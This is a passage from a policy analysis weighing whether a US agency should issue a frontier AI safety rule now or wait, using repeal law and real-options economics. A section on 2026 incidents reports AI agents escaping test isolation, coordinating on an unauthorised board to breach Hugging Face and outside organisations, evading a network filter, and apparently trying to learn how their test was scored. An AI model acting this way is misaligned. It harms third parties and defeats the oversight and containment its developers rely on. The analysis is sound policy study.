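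Lost innovation is the hardest to classify. A developer that postponed a model because of the rule can train it after repeal, but users will still have gone years without it, and a start-up that closed may never reopen. Analysts can rarely measure such losses, because nobody keeps records of products that companies never made. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, which is some evidence that technical leads are temporary. If capabilities spread that quickly, a country that fell behind under a bad rule could probably catch up after repealing it. Catching up on tests might not win back market share, though, because customers who had moved to a foreign supplier might stay there.

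### The law of repeal

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make rules, an agency must follow the same process to repeal a rule as to issue one (American Action Forum, *Is Deregulation Faster than Regulation?*, 2017). It must publish a proposal, invite public comment, respond to significant comments and issue a final rule. OIRA also reviews significant repeals, and the regulatory analysis for a large one must count the protection the public would lose.

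The Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that an agency rescinding a rule must give a reasoned explanation for changing course, and that it owes more of an explanation than an agency that declines to regulate in the first place. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts. In 1981 it rescinded the requirement, before any carmaker had to comply, because most of them planned to use automatic belts that drivers could easily detach. The Court held the repeal unlawful because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone and had dismissed the benefits of automatic belts too quickly.

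The Court softened this somewhat in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). An agency need not prove that its new policy is better than the old one, but it must explain itself more fully if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings or if people have relied heavily on the old one.

For a frontier AI rule, the burden of justifying a repeal would be lightest in the situation that real options theory assumes, where the agency has learned more about the risk. An agency that had studied the risk for two years and found it low would have the evidence a court looks for. Repeal would be harder for an agency that had no new evidence and was acting because the presidency had changed hands.

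Agencies can skip notice and comment for "good cause", such as when a change is minor or delay would harm the public interest. Repealing a disputed safety rule would rarely count as minor. A president can order an agency to start a repeal, but it is less clear whether he can repeal a rule himself. Safety+Health's *Unmaking a rule* cites a Congressional Research Service report that left the question partly open.

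New presidents have also withdrawn rules that the previous administration had finished but not yet published. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Quantifying the Effects of Humane Society v. Department of Agriculture* found few such withdrawals at two recent transitions, though some stopped important rules. The federal appeals court in Washington limited this practice in 2022.

Congress can undo a rule faster. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must submit each new rule to both houses before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to disapprove the rule using special procedures, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The president must sign the resolution, or Congress must override his veto, so this method works mainly when a new president takes office and Congress still has time to disapprove his predecessor's last rules.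 The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that objects to such repeals, examined 15 rules from the end of the Obama administration. Congress took 48 days on average to repeal them, and 12 days for a rule on internet privacy.

None of these routes would let the agency abolish a rule that a statute requires. The Under Secretary could relax the FRONTIER Act's main regulations after learning that the risk was low, but only Congress could remove the duty to have them.

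### How often agencies change their rules

The Center for Growth and Opportunity supports its claim with an estimate by the consulting firm Deloitte that 67.4 percent of federal regulations have never been updated. The estimate shows that agencies seldom revise most of their rules, but it doesn't measure how hard those rules would have been to change. Agencies may have left some of them alone because they still work, though others may be obsolete.

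*Dynamic Rulemaking*, a 2017 study by Wagner, West and colleagues, found much more revision in four regulatory programs that it followed from the mid-1970s onward. The programs, run by three agencies, covered workplace safety, broadcasting, chemical testing and toxic air pollution. The study counted any final rule that changed, added to or withdrew part of an earlier one as a revision. The agencies had revised 73 percent of the 183 original rules at least once and had issued 462 revisions in all, about two and a half per original rule. The Environmental Protection Agency had revised nearly 90 percent of its rules, and the other two agencies slightly more than half of theirs.

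Many of the revisions were tiny. In one, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration corrected "of" to "or" in a table. Others were significant. In a "technical" correction, the same agency changed "should" to "shall", which turned advice about concrete construction into a legal duty. Only a third of the revisions went through formal notice and comment, which suggests that agencies can often adjust a rule with much less effort than it takes to write one.

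The two figures can both be right, because Wagner and colleagues chose a few programs with active industries, while Deloitte's estimate covers federal regulation generally. A frontier AI rule would probably resemble the programs in the study, with changing technology and companies that complain when a requirement stops making sense. Wagner and colleagues found that regulated companies prompted many of the revisions. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the study found that presidents had little influence in most cases, although courts prompted some of the more important changes.

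The study supports only the narrower conclusion that agencies regularly amend existing rules. It did not measure how often they repeal a rule outright or how long repeal takes. The ability to amend could still matter a lot for frontier AI, because an agency is more likely to find that it set a threshold or a testing requirement badly than that it should never have regulated. An amendment would reduce the remaining costs but, like repeal, would not recover money already spent.

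### AI measures that governments have reversed or postponed

Governments have already abandoned or delayed several AI measures, but the revocation of Executive Order 14110 is little evidence that a federal AI regulation would be easy to undo. President Biden signed the order in October 2023. Among other things, it told the Department of Commerce to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president can revoke an executive order without notice, a comment period or a reasoned explanation. Commerce had proposed a rule requiring regular reports but had never finished it, so there was no regulation to repeal.

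The AI Diffusion Rule is a better test. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security published it in January 2025 to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips and of the weights (the numerical parameters learned in training) of the most advanced models. Companies including Nvidia opposed the rule, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Most of its requirements were due to apply from 15 May. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it.

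The reversal of the Diffusion Rule took practical effect immediately, but the legal repeal took another 18 months. The bureau sent a final rule to OIRA on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026 GAO, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that the promise not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

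The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the unenforced rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case. The bureau rescinded most of the rule, including the control on model weights, on 19 November 2026. The bureau said the rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

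The repeal also brought new restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes licence requirements for chips sent to five more countries, and for chips in data centres that provide substantial computing power to Chinese companies. This supports another point from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, that an industry remains exposed to new regulation after a repeal. But companies face the same threat while an agency waits, so the threat can't count only against acting now.

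The European Union postponed part of its AI Act by legislation. Duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, were to begin in August 2026, with a further year for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies that had prepared early had spent money sooner than they needed to, but had not necessarily wasted it, because the duties remain in law.

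Governments halted both the Diffusion Rule and the European duties just before companies had to comply. These cases show that governments can halt an AI rule before companies have spent most of the money needed to comply. They give little guidance on how hard it would be to undo a rule three years later, after developers had rebuilt their systems around it and auditors had come to depend on it.

Some evidence from outside AI suggests that agencies can also repeal a rule already in force. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Reverses Biden-Era Firearms Export Control Rule* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the same bureau rescinded its rule restricting firearms exports "in its entirety". Manufacturers had told the bureau that the restrictions would cost them hundreds of millions of dollars a year in lost sales, and these continuing losses gave them a strong reason to ask for repeal. A company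 that has paid most of its costs at the start has less reason to ask. The invented AI rule falls between these two cases because a third of its cost is upfront.

Export controls are also unusually easy to change because the Export Control Reform Act exempts them from the ordinary notice-and-comment requirements and from most court review of the kind that defeated the repeal in *State Farm*. A frontier AI safety rule would have no such exemption unless Congress wrote one. A federal promise not to enforce the rule might also give developers less relief. Under the June 2026 draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, state attorneys general could sometimes sue for penalties themselves, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

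The option to repeal a rule is valuable only if the agency uses it when the risk proves low. The two American reversals followed a change of president, and neither followed a finding that the risk was low. If new presidents repeal rules for other reasons, the public may gain nothing from a rule being easy to repeal. Suppose the invented rule had an even chance of repeal after two years, whatever the agency had learned. Its expected benefits would fall from $8 billion to $4 billion and its expected costs only from $6 billion to $5 billion, turning a $2 billion net gain into a $1 billion net loss.

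### When the absence of a rule becomes entrenched

An agency that waits may also find it harder to regulate later. Abiri describes a common argument that the United States must remove restraints on AI to beat China, and can write rules once it has secured its lead. OpenAI and Google have both presented AI policy in terms of international competition. If leads last only months, as Abiri believes, the United States will never have a secure lead, and officials can use the same argument to put off rules every year.

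His essay is more convincing about how officials and companies use the argument than about whether the argument permanently prevents rules. He acknowledges that Congress rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, and three states have since adopted frontier-safety statutes. Industry influence looks like political support for an existing rule in that both are real obstacles a majority can still overcome.

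Investment can do more lasting damage to the option of regulating later. Without a rule, companies build data centres, sign contracts and design products assuming none is coming, and a later rule may force them to redo some of this work. Suppose two years of such investment raised the cost of the invented rule from $6 billion to $8 billion. Waiting would then be worth 0.4 × (20 − 8) = $4.8 billion instead of $5.6 billion, before any deduction for harm. Companies with more to lose would presumably also oppose the rule more strongly.

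The November 2026 export rule shows the problem on a small scale. Data centres already providing substantial computing power to Chinese companies got 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", which suggests some operators may dispute them. Existing investment made the rule more contentious but did not prevent it.

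Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could remove existing state rules. For three years, unless Congress extended the period, the June draft would have overridden state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. The draft's own transparency and audit duties would also have ended after three years. A later Congress could have extended preemption without renewing those duties, leaving developers with neither those federal duties nor the overridden state ones. States could legislate again once preemption ended, but by then they might have lost the staff and experience to enforce their laws.

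The Congressional Review Act creates the firmest legal barrier to reissuing a rule. After Congress disapproves a rule, the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same form", as Pillsbury notes, unless a new statute authorises it. An ordinary repeal leaves the agency free to regulate again. In February 2017 Congress disapproved a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that made oil and mining companies disclose their payments to governments, even though an earlier statute required the commission to have such a rule. The commission did not adopt a different version until December 2020. An Under Secretary who waited until the last months of a presidency to issue a frontier AI rule would risk Congress disapproving it and barring a similar one.

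## What an unregulated interval could cost

Money that developers spend complying with a rule is irreversible, just as the damage from a catastrophe is. Circular A-4's passage on delay mentions only the compliance spending. Environmental economists have long studied both kinds of loss, because a utility can't recover the price of the filters it installs at a power station, and a lake that turns acidic may stay that way. They found that unrecoverable spending is a reason to wait and irreversible damage is a reason to act, and that theory alone doesn't settle which reason is stronger.

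### Sunk costs and sunk benefits

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calls the irreversible damage that a policy averts its "sunk benefit", the counterpart of its sunk costs. An analyst who treats the decision as now or never ignores both. Ignoring the sunk costs biases the analysis toward adopting the policy, and ignoring the sunk benefits biases it against adoption.

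*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2001) uses an example to show how close the choice between acting now and waiting can be. A government can stop a pollutant at a sunk cost of $2 billion. Factories emit 300,000 tons a year, and the accumulated stock decays by 2 percent a year. Each ton in the stock now does $20 of damage a year. In ten years the government will learn whether that damage has fallen to $10 or risen to $30, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 4 percent, stopping the pollution now has benefits of $2.5 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors acting now.

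Waiting ten years turns out to be slightly better. The government postpones the expense, and avoids it entirely if the damage proves low, which saves $1.330 billion on average. The extra pollution costs $1.243 billion. Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result:

| Assumption | Saving from waiting | Extra damage from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $1.330bn | $1.243bn | Wait |
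| Pollution decays at 1 percent a year | $1.330bn | $1.492bn | Act now |
| Repeal recovers 90 percent of the cost | $0.726bn | $0.824bn | Act now |
| Future damage is $0 or $40 a ton | $1.330bn | $0.824bn | Wait |

In the second row the damage lasts longer, so allowing it does more harm. In the third, the government can stop the pollution now and get most of its money back if the damage proves low. Repeal is worthwhile only if it recovers more than 62.5 percent of the cost, because the policy still does some good in the low-damage case. The invented AI rule has no benefit when the risk is low, so officials would gain by repealing it however little of the cost they recovered. If a real rule did some good even when the risk was low, the option to repeal it would be worth less.

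In the last row, a wider range of possible damage makes waiting more attractive. If the damage proves high, the government adopts the policy in year ten anyway, so having waited makes no difference after that. Waiting changes what happens after year ten only if the damage proves low, which Pindyck calls a "good news principle". But he widens the range while holding the average damage fixed. An official who learns that an AI catastrophe could be worse than she had thought will usually raise her estimate of the average damage too, which increases the expected harm from waiting.

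The government might also choose how much pollution to cut. Suppose each further ton costs more to eliminate than the last. If the first ton costs $4,000, waiting is better by $68 million, but if it costs $1,000, acting now is better by $76 million. A frontier AI rule that began with cheap duties, such as reporting incidents, would therefore be easier to justify early than one that began with its most expensive requirements.

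Other versions of the model favor delay more strongly. Under his main assumptions, Pindyck finds that if the government can act at any time and all the policy's costs are sunk, it should wait until the benefits are more than twice the costs. In his 1998 models, greater uncertainty always leads to greater delay. Pindyck explains that adopting a policy commits society to lower emissions from then on, while waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution. He concedes that treating every cost as sunk may be extreme.

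His explanation suits a pollutant that builds up slowly better than it suits frontier AI, because a developer could publish a dangerous model or lose control of one during even a short delay. One more month of waiting could then do far more harm than it would if the harm built up gradually.

### Learning as a reason for more or less precaution

Arrow and Fisher argued for preserving more when better information is expected, and many economists assumed that their argument also justified larger early cuts in greenhouse gases.

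*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) considers two opposing reasons for caution. A government may want to emit less today in case the damage proves permanent, or to invest less in pollution controls in case the investment proves wasted. Faster learning calls for lower initial emissions if the controls involve no sunk cost, but it can call for higher or lower emissions if the cost is even partly sunk. A temporary policy may ease the conflict. Simulations in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggested that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility.

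Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that even the simplest model of global warming failed to meet the mathematical conditions under which Arrow and Fisher's result had been shown to hold more generally. When they added learning to a numerical model of warming, the optimal level of abatement now was lower, for most parameter values, than if no better information were coming.

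Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found an exact condition for a problem in which people consume a product that may prove toxic, the damage depends on total consumption, and scientists learn more about the toxicity between the two periods. Better science lets people adapt later, which is a reason to consume freely now. But people who plan to adapt will consume heavily if the early news is good, so they also expect to bear more risk later. If they are cautious about future risk, they will prepare by consuming less today.

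Which effect wins depends on two properties of the utility function v, which measures how much people value each level of wealth. Risk aversion is −v″/v′ and describes how much they dislike a gamble. Prudence is −v‴/v″ and describes how much more they save when their future becomes riskier. The prospect of learning justifies more precaution today only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion:

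−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′)

Economists most often use utility functions with a constant coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. At wealth x, prudence is then (γ + 1)/x and risk aversion is γ/x, so the condition reduces to γ < 1. Economists often set γ at 1 or higher. If γ is 2, for example, the prospect of better science is a reason to consume more of the product now.

Gollier and colleagues describe their condition as restrictive but plausible, and find it basically the same whether or not people can undo their earlier consumption. In a related chapter, *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich conclude that the advice to preserve flexibility under uncertainty has "a weak economic basis", because other effects can outweigh it.

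These papers are about whether expecting to learn more should change how much a government does today, and they don't make a case against precaution. A government that should do somewhat less because better information is coming may still need to do a great deal. Under this theory, neither the irreversibility of a catastrophe nor that of compliance costs is enough to settle the argument over a frontier AI rule. Advocates and opponents both have to estimate how much is at stake on each side.

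### Sunstein's precautionary principles

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran OIRA, tried to give irreversible harm special weight without ignoring costs. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed two principles. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should be willing to pay something to keep the option of preventing it. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case, partly because people tend to neglect the expected harm from unlikely disasters. When regulators can't assign probabilities, he thought, it may sometimes make sense to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

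For frontier AI, the first principle would justify spending money now on measures that keep later control possible. The second would require an agency to count a small chance of an enormous loss at its full expected value.

An opponent of the rule can invoke both principles too. If slower AI development delayed a medical treatment, the deaths of people waiting for it would be irreversible. An opponent could also describe a worst case in which the rule gave another country a decisive military advantage. Sunstein acknowledged that precautions can themselves cause irreversible losses. Once the agency has to compare the size and likelihood of the losses on both sides, it can't use his principles to make the choice, but it can still use them to check that it hasn't left the catastrophe out.

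Some precautionary principles are stronger than Sunstein's and require regulators to ban or control any activity with an uncertain risk of significant harm. Richard Stewart, another legal scholar, calls this approach conceptually unsound in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty* and says uncertainty as such doesn't justify precaution. He still wants regulators to consider the public's aversion to large harms and the value of getting more information before they allow a risky activity to proceed. Waiting for that information would delay the activity rather than the rule, as in Livermore's argument about offshore drilling.

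Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply the precautionary principle to AI. They argue that international law, including the right to life, obliges governments to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI even though scientists disagree about its probability. They accept that most experts who warn of the danger don't claim it is likely. They reject uncertainty as an excuse for postponing action, whereas in real options theory it can be a reason to wait. But a duty to regulate doesn't establish which rule to issue or how much protection a particular rule would provide, and what would be lost by delaying depends on both.

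Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, warn that interested parties can exploit a lack of evidence for their own ends, including protectionism. An established AI developer could call for precaution to burden smaller competitors. An agency therefore has reason to look closely at who is asking for precaution, though a self-interested developer may still be right about the danger.

### The probability at which waiting stops paying

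In the invented example, waiting two years was worth $3.6 billion more than acting now before any deduction for harm during the wait. The following figures, also invented, supply that deduction. Suppose that if the risk is high, a catastrophe costing $1,000 billion occurs during the two years with probability q, and that the rule would have prevented a quarter of such catastrophes. The cost of delay is then:

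D = 0.4 × 0.25 × $1,000 billion × q = $100 billion × q

Waiting and acting now are equally good when D is $3.6 billion, so the break-even value of q is 3.6 percent. The agency should wait if it thinks q is lower and act if it thinks q is higher. Because q applies only if the risk is high, which has a probability of 0.4, the overall chance of catastrophe over the two years at the break-even value is 1.44 percent, or about one in 70.

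For a sense of scale, if an agency valued each death averted at $13 million, a loss of $1,000 billion would correspond to about 77,000 deaths. If the loss were $10,000 billion, the break-even value of q would fall to 0.36 percent. The share of catastrophes that the rule prevents matters just as much:

| Loss from the catastrophe | Rule prevents 10 percent | Rule prevents 25 percent | Rule prevents 50 percent |
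|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | 90% | 36% | 18% |
| $1,000bn | 9% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| $10,000bn | 0.9% | 0.36% | 0.18% |

The entries are break-even values of q. A weak rule against a very large danger can have the same break-even value as a strong rule against a smaller one, so an advocate needs to show how effective the rule would be as well as how large the catastrophe could be.

These figures are lower if the rule can be repealed. If an immediate repeal could save the last $2 billion of the rule's cost, as in the earlier case, the advantage of waiting would be $2.4 billion and the break-even value of q would be 2.4 percent.

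The rule's later benefits do not affect the comparison between acting now and waiting, because the agency issues the rule in the high-risk case either way. If the rule yielded $200 billion in that case instead of $20 billion, both options would be worth far more, but the difference between them would stay the same. An official who is unsure about the distant future can still compare the two, provided she is confident that the rule would be worth issuing if the risk proved high.

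The example makes several simplifications that raise the break-even point and so favor waiting. It counts only one kind of catastrophe, not smaller harms. If the rule also prevented $1 billion of ordinary damage during the wait, the break-even value of q would fall to 2.6 percent. The example also assumes that waiting would reveal the truth for certain. Finally, it treats one loss of $1,000 billion as no worse than a thousand losses of $1 billion, though most people would pay extra to avoid the single large loss.

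The example also leaves out considerations that favor waiting. It assumes the rule protects the public from the day the agency issues it, but a real rule would take time to work. It ignores harm the rule itself might cause, for instance by moving development to countries with weaker safeguards. It also holds the danger constant over the two years, although the danger could change as capabilities grow.

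The break-even calculation already accounts for the permanence of the loss, as long as the $1,000 billion covers only harm that no later action could repair. If later action could repair half of that amount, the loss would be $500 billion and the break-even value of q would rise to 7.2 percent. An analyst who used the full $1,000 billion and then added a premium for irreversibility would count the permanence twice.

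### Which AI harms can be undone

Serious AI harms differ in how much a later decision could repair, although people often call them all irreversible. Some harms also destroy the ability to make a later decision, which is a separate problem.

Intrusion into computer systems is usually the easiest of these harms to repair. The victim can shut out the intruder, replace passwords and rebuild its machines from backups. But it can't undo the theft of data, and it may not find every hidden way back in. An intrusion into a hospital or power grid could also kill people before anyone restored the system.

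When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and keep them. The developer can't recall the copies or force their owners to install a safety update, and a skilled user can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The weights may do no harm, but the developer has given up the option of withholding them. Publishing weights is similar to developing wild land in Arrow and Fisher's problem. Gollier and colleagues thought that irreversibility rarely constrained climate policy in the strict sense, since future governments were unlikely to want negative emissions, but a government that discovered a dangerous capability in published weights would want to withdraw them.

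Even so, the danger from old weights may fade as newer models surpass them and defenders learn to counter what they can do, much as pollution decays in Pindyck's model. Publishing weights also lets outside researchers study a model and small companies build on it. A ban on publication would lose some of those benefits while it lasted.

Dangerous knowledge is harder to contain than model weights. If a model helped someone work out how to make a pathogen more contagious, that person could remember the method and teach it to others even after the model was gone. Governments could still reduce the harm by restricting laboratory equipment and genetic material or by stockpiling vaccines, but society might have to pay for these measures indefinitely.

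The deaths from a mass-casualty attack would be irreversible, but the government would probably still be able to regulate afterwards and be more willing to do so. In the example, the country would suffer the $1,000 billion loss but keep the option to issue the rule, which could prevent another attack.

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer can't stop it, has the widest range of possible harm. In a mild case, engineers find the system and shut it down within hours or days. In the most extreme case that researchers discuss, nobody can ever shut it down, and people lose the power to decide what happens next. Waiting for better information then has no value, because nobody can act on it. No dollar figure describes that outcome well, and a break-even table that stops at $10,000 billion doesn't cover it.

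A two-year delay involves different risks for different parts of a rule. The agency could use the next revision to correct a poor standard for reporting intrusions. But if it postponed a safeguard against publishing a dangerous model, a single release during the delay could make the safeguard useless for that model.

### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 provided some evidence about how likely such harms are and how easily people can repair them. Between 11 and 13 July, attackers broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that a large group of its own AI agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking ability.

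METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. OpenAI had believed the agents were isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

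Anthropic then reported on 30 July that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident, and OpenAI reported that an agent had evaded a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI also reported that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

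The incidents show that frontier models can break into real organisations without being told to, and that two leading developers failed to keep them inside a test. The published accounts describe breached computers, but no deaths or physical destruction. Because no such breach has led to catastrophe yet, the incidents don't show how often one would.

An official can still use the incidents to revise her estimate of the risk. Suppose she thinks they were twice as likely if the risk from frontier models is high as if it is low. Her probability that the risk is high should then rise from 40 to about 57 percent. That makes a useless rule less likely and a harmful delay more likely, so the break-even value of q falls by half, from 3.6 to 1.8 percent. If she thinks poorly designed tests would have produced the same incidents whether the risk is high or low, her estimate shouldn't change.

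The evidence on reversibility is mixed. The companies stopped the activity, and victims can repair most of the damage the companies described. But Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and Anthropic disclosed some of its breaches months after they began. A faster or more destructive attack could have done lasting damage in that time.

### Whether the rule would have prevented them

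The FRONTIER Act would probably not have prevented the July attack even if Congress had passed it in January 2026. Large developers' frameworks would not have been due until January 2027.

Even if the whole system had been running for some time, a yearly audit could easily have missed the faults that let the agents out, because they were in particular test setups, which engineers can change every week. OpenAI's framework would still have had to address the danger of a model escaping the company's control, and an outside assessor might have asked whether the test agents could reach one another or the internet.

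California's frontier AI statute is a discouraging precedent. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, and the July attack happened anyway. One failure doesn't prove that frameworks achieve nothing, since nobody can observe the incidents they may have prevented. The federal bill would also go further by adding independent verification. Even so, the rule's supporters probably need to show that it would prevent a quarter of catastrophes, which does not look like a cautious assumption. If the true share were 10 percent, the break-even value of q would be 9 percent for the $1,000 billion loss.

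The rule might do more after an incident than before one, because the Secretary of Commerce could use the bill's emergency orders without relying on the developer to stop voluntarily. Developers did act voluntarily in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack and again in September, and shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. These decisions belong in the no-action baseline and reduce the benefit of a rule. But a company can abandon a voluntary pause when a competitor catches up, so an agency shouldn't assume that developers will always pause.

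### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics of early regulation can read the same record as support for waiting. Companies contained every incident, and investigators learned a good deal about how agents communicate and escape, with far less harm than a catastrophe would have caused. The developers tightened their controls without a federal rule. An agency that had written its requirements in 2025 might have focused on other dangers and missed how hundreds of agents could coordinate. The record also lends some support to Rinehart's view that detection matters more than prevention, since people detected the attacks and responded.

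Each contained incident gives the agency information that it would otherwise have had to wait or pay for, so a rule written after July 2026 should be better than one written before. But this can also be a reason to shorten the wait, because once the agency has learned what it can from these incidents, another two years of delay would need some further benefit to justify it.

The record of containment is less reassuring than it sounds. In September, an agent evaded the network filter even though OpenAI had strengthened its controls after the July episode. The September episode was much smaller, and OpenAI stopped the training run. Those facts are consistent with a company that is improving, but they don't establish that it is improving faster than its models are becoming more capable.

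A short run of contained incidents also can't rule out a substantial danger. If six independent incidents each had a 10 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would still be about a 53 percent chance that none of them did. The sceptics may be right that the danger is small, but on the invented figures their argument requires q to be below 3.6 percent, and six good outcomes are far too few to establish that.

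## What waiting would teach, and what only use would teach

In the invented example, the agency learned the truth about frontier AI by waiting two years. What a real agency learned would depend on what companies, researchers and the agency itself did in the meantime.

### Three ways to learn about a dangerous technology

Some information comes with time, as scientists publish results, other governments try their own rules, and slow harms show up in statistics. Other information comes only from use. Nobody can find out how a capable chatbot changes the way students study until they have one. An agency can also get information by paying for research and tests or by making companies report what they see. That costs money and may need a statute, but it lets the agency choose the question.

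In Arrow and Fisher's problem, the official who waits leaves the land undeveloped, but an agency that delays an AI rule leaves companies free to train and release models. When economists recommend delay so that society can learn, they usually mean delaying the technology, which for frontier AI would probably require a rule. An agency that defers its rule learns from the models' use, while the public is exposed to whatever goes wrong.

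### Learning from the absence of disaster

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses in many sectors (a "disaster"). A sector using it by then may be unable to switch back, in which case the damage continues.

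Society begins with a probability μ that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ. Each quiet year is therefore mildly good news, and the probability falls according to Bayes's rule:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a planner should switch a sector when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the immediate gain in output, where Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies. The right side is the expected loss, which is the current risk of disaster, μλ, times the chance η that the sector can't switch back, times the present value of being stuck. In that last term, d is the damage per unit of the new technology's output, ρ is the discount rate, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the new and old technologies.

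As μ falls, the planner switches more sectors, starting with the least dangerous. In an illustrative calibration, μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent a year, and half of the affected sectors can't switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage grows along with the technology's capabilities, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

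The result depends on the assumption that society learns at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does, so the planner can hold the technology back and still find out whether it is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption mostly for simplicity, and they acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or add to the risk.

The paper's model supports slowing the technology, so citing it as a reason for an agency to delay the rule would get its policy advice backwards. Without regulation, private firms generally adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can be better than no regulation.

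The calibration also shows that a quiet period provides little information, since two years without a disaster lower μ only from 20 percent to about 18.4 percent. In the invented AI example, the agency starts with a 40 percent probability of high risk and should issue the rule whenever that probability exceeds 30 percent, because 0.3 × $20 billion equals the $6 billion cost. If a dangerous technology had a 5 percent chance each year of proving dangerous, two quiet years would lower the agency's probability to 37.6 percent, and it would still issue the rule. Its decision would change only after almost nine quiet years.

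### Learning through use

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, starts from the opposite assumption, that society can learn about harm only by using AI. The January 2024 manuscript of the article sets out a model with two periods. Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. The planner thinks it harmful with probability μ. If she allows a share x of all possible use in the first period and the technology is harmful, she sees a signal of harm with probability x. If she sees none, her probability falls to

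μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + (1 − μ)]

Suppose she can reverse the adoption. She can then allow full use, find out, and stop if the news is bad. With a discount factor δ, this is worth b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b. The first two terms are the expected result in the first period, and the third is the benefit of carrying on if the technology proves harmless. Full use is worthwhile if

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

(The manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoff formula gives a plus.) Without the prospect of learning, the planner should allow use only if the probability of harm, μ, is below b/d. With invented values of 1 for b, 4 for d and 0.9 for δ, learning raises the highest acceptable probability of harm from 25 percent to about 39 percent. The planner might therefore be right to try the technology even if she expects it to do more harm than good.

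If the planner can't reverse adoption, she still learns from early use, but the use she has allowed continues whatever she learns. With the same values, a planner who puts the probability at 20 percent would allow full use if she expected to learn nothing, but because she can learn, she should allow only about 69 percent. A planner who puts it at 27 percent would otherwise allow none, but should allow about 45 percent in order to learn.

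Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which information arrives at a fixed rate without any use, as it does for Acemoglu and Lensman. The table gives the effect of each kind of learning on first-period use, compared with a planner who can't learn:

| How the planner learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower if she is optimistic, and possibly faster if she is pessimistic |
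| In the lab | No change | Slower if she is optimistic, no change if she is pessimistic |

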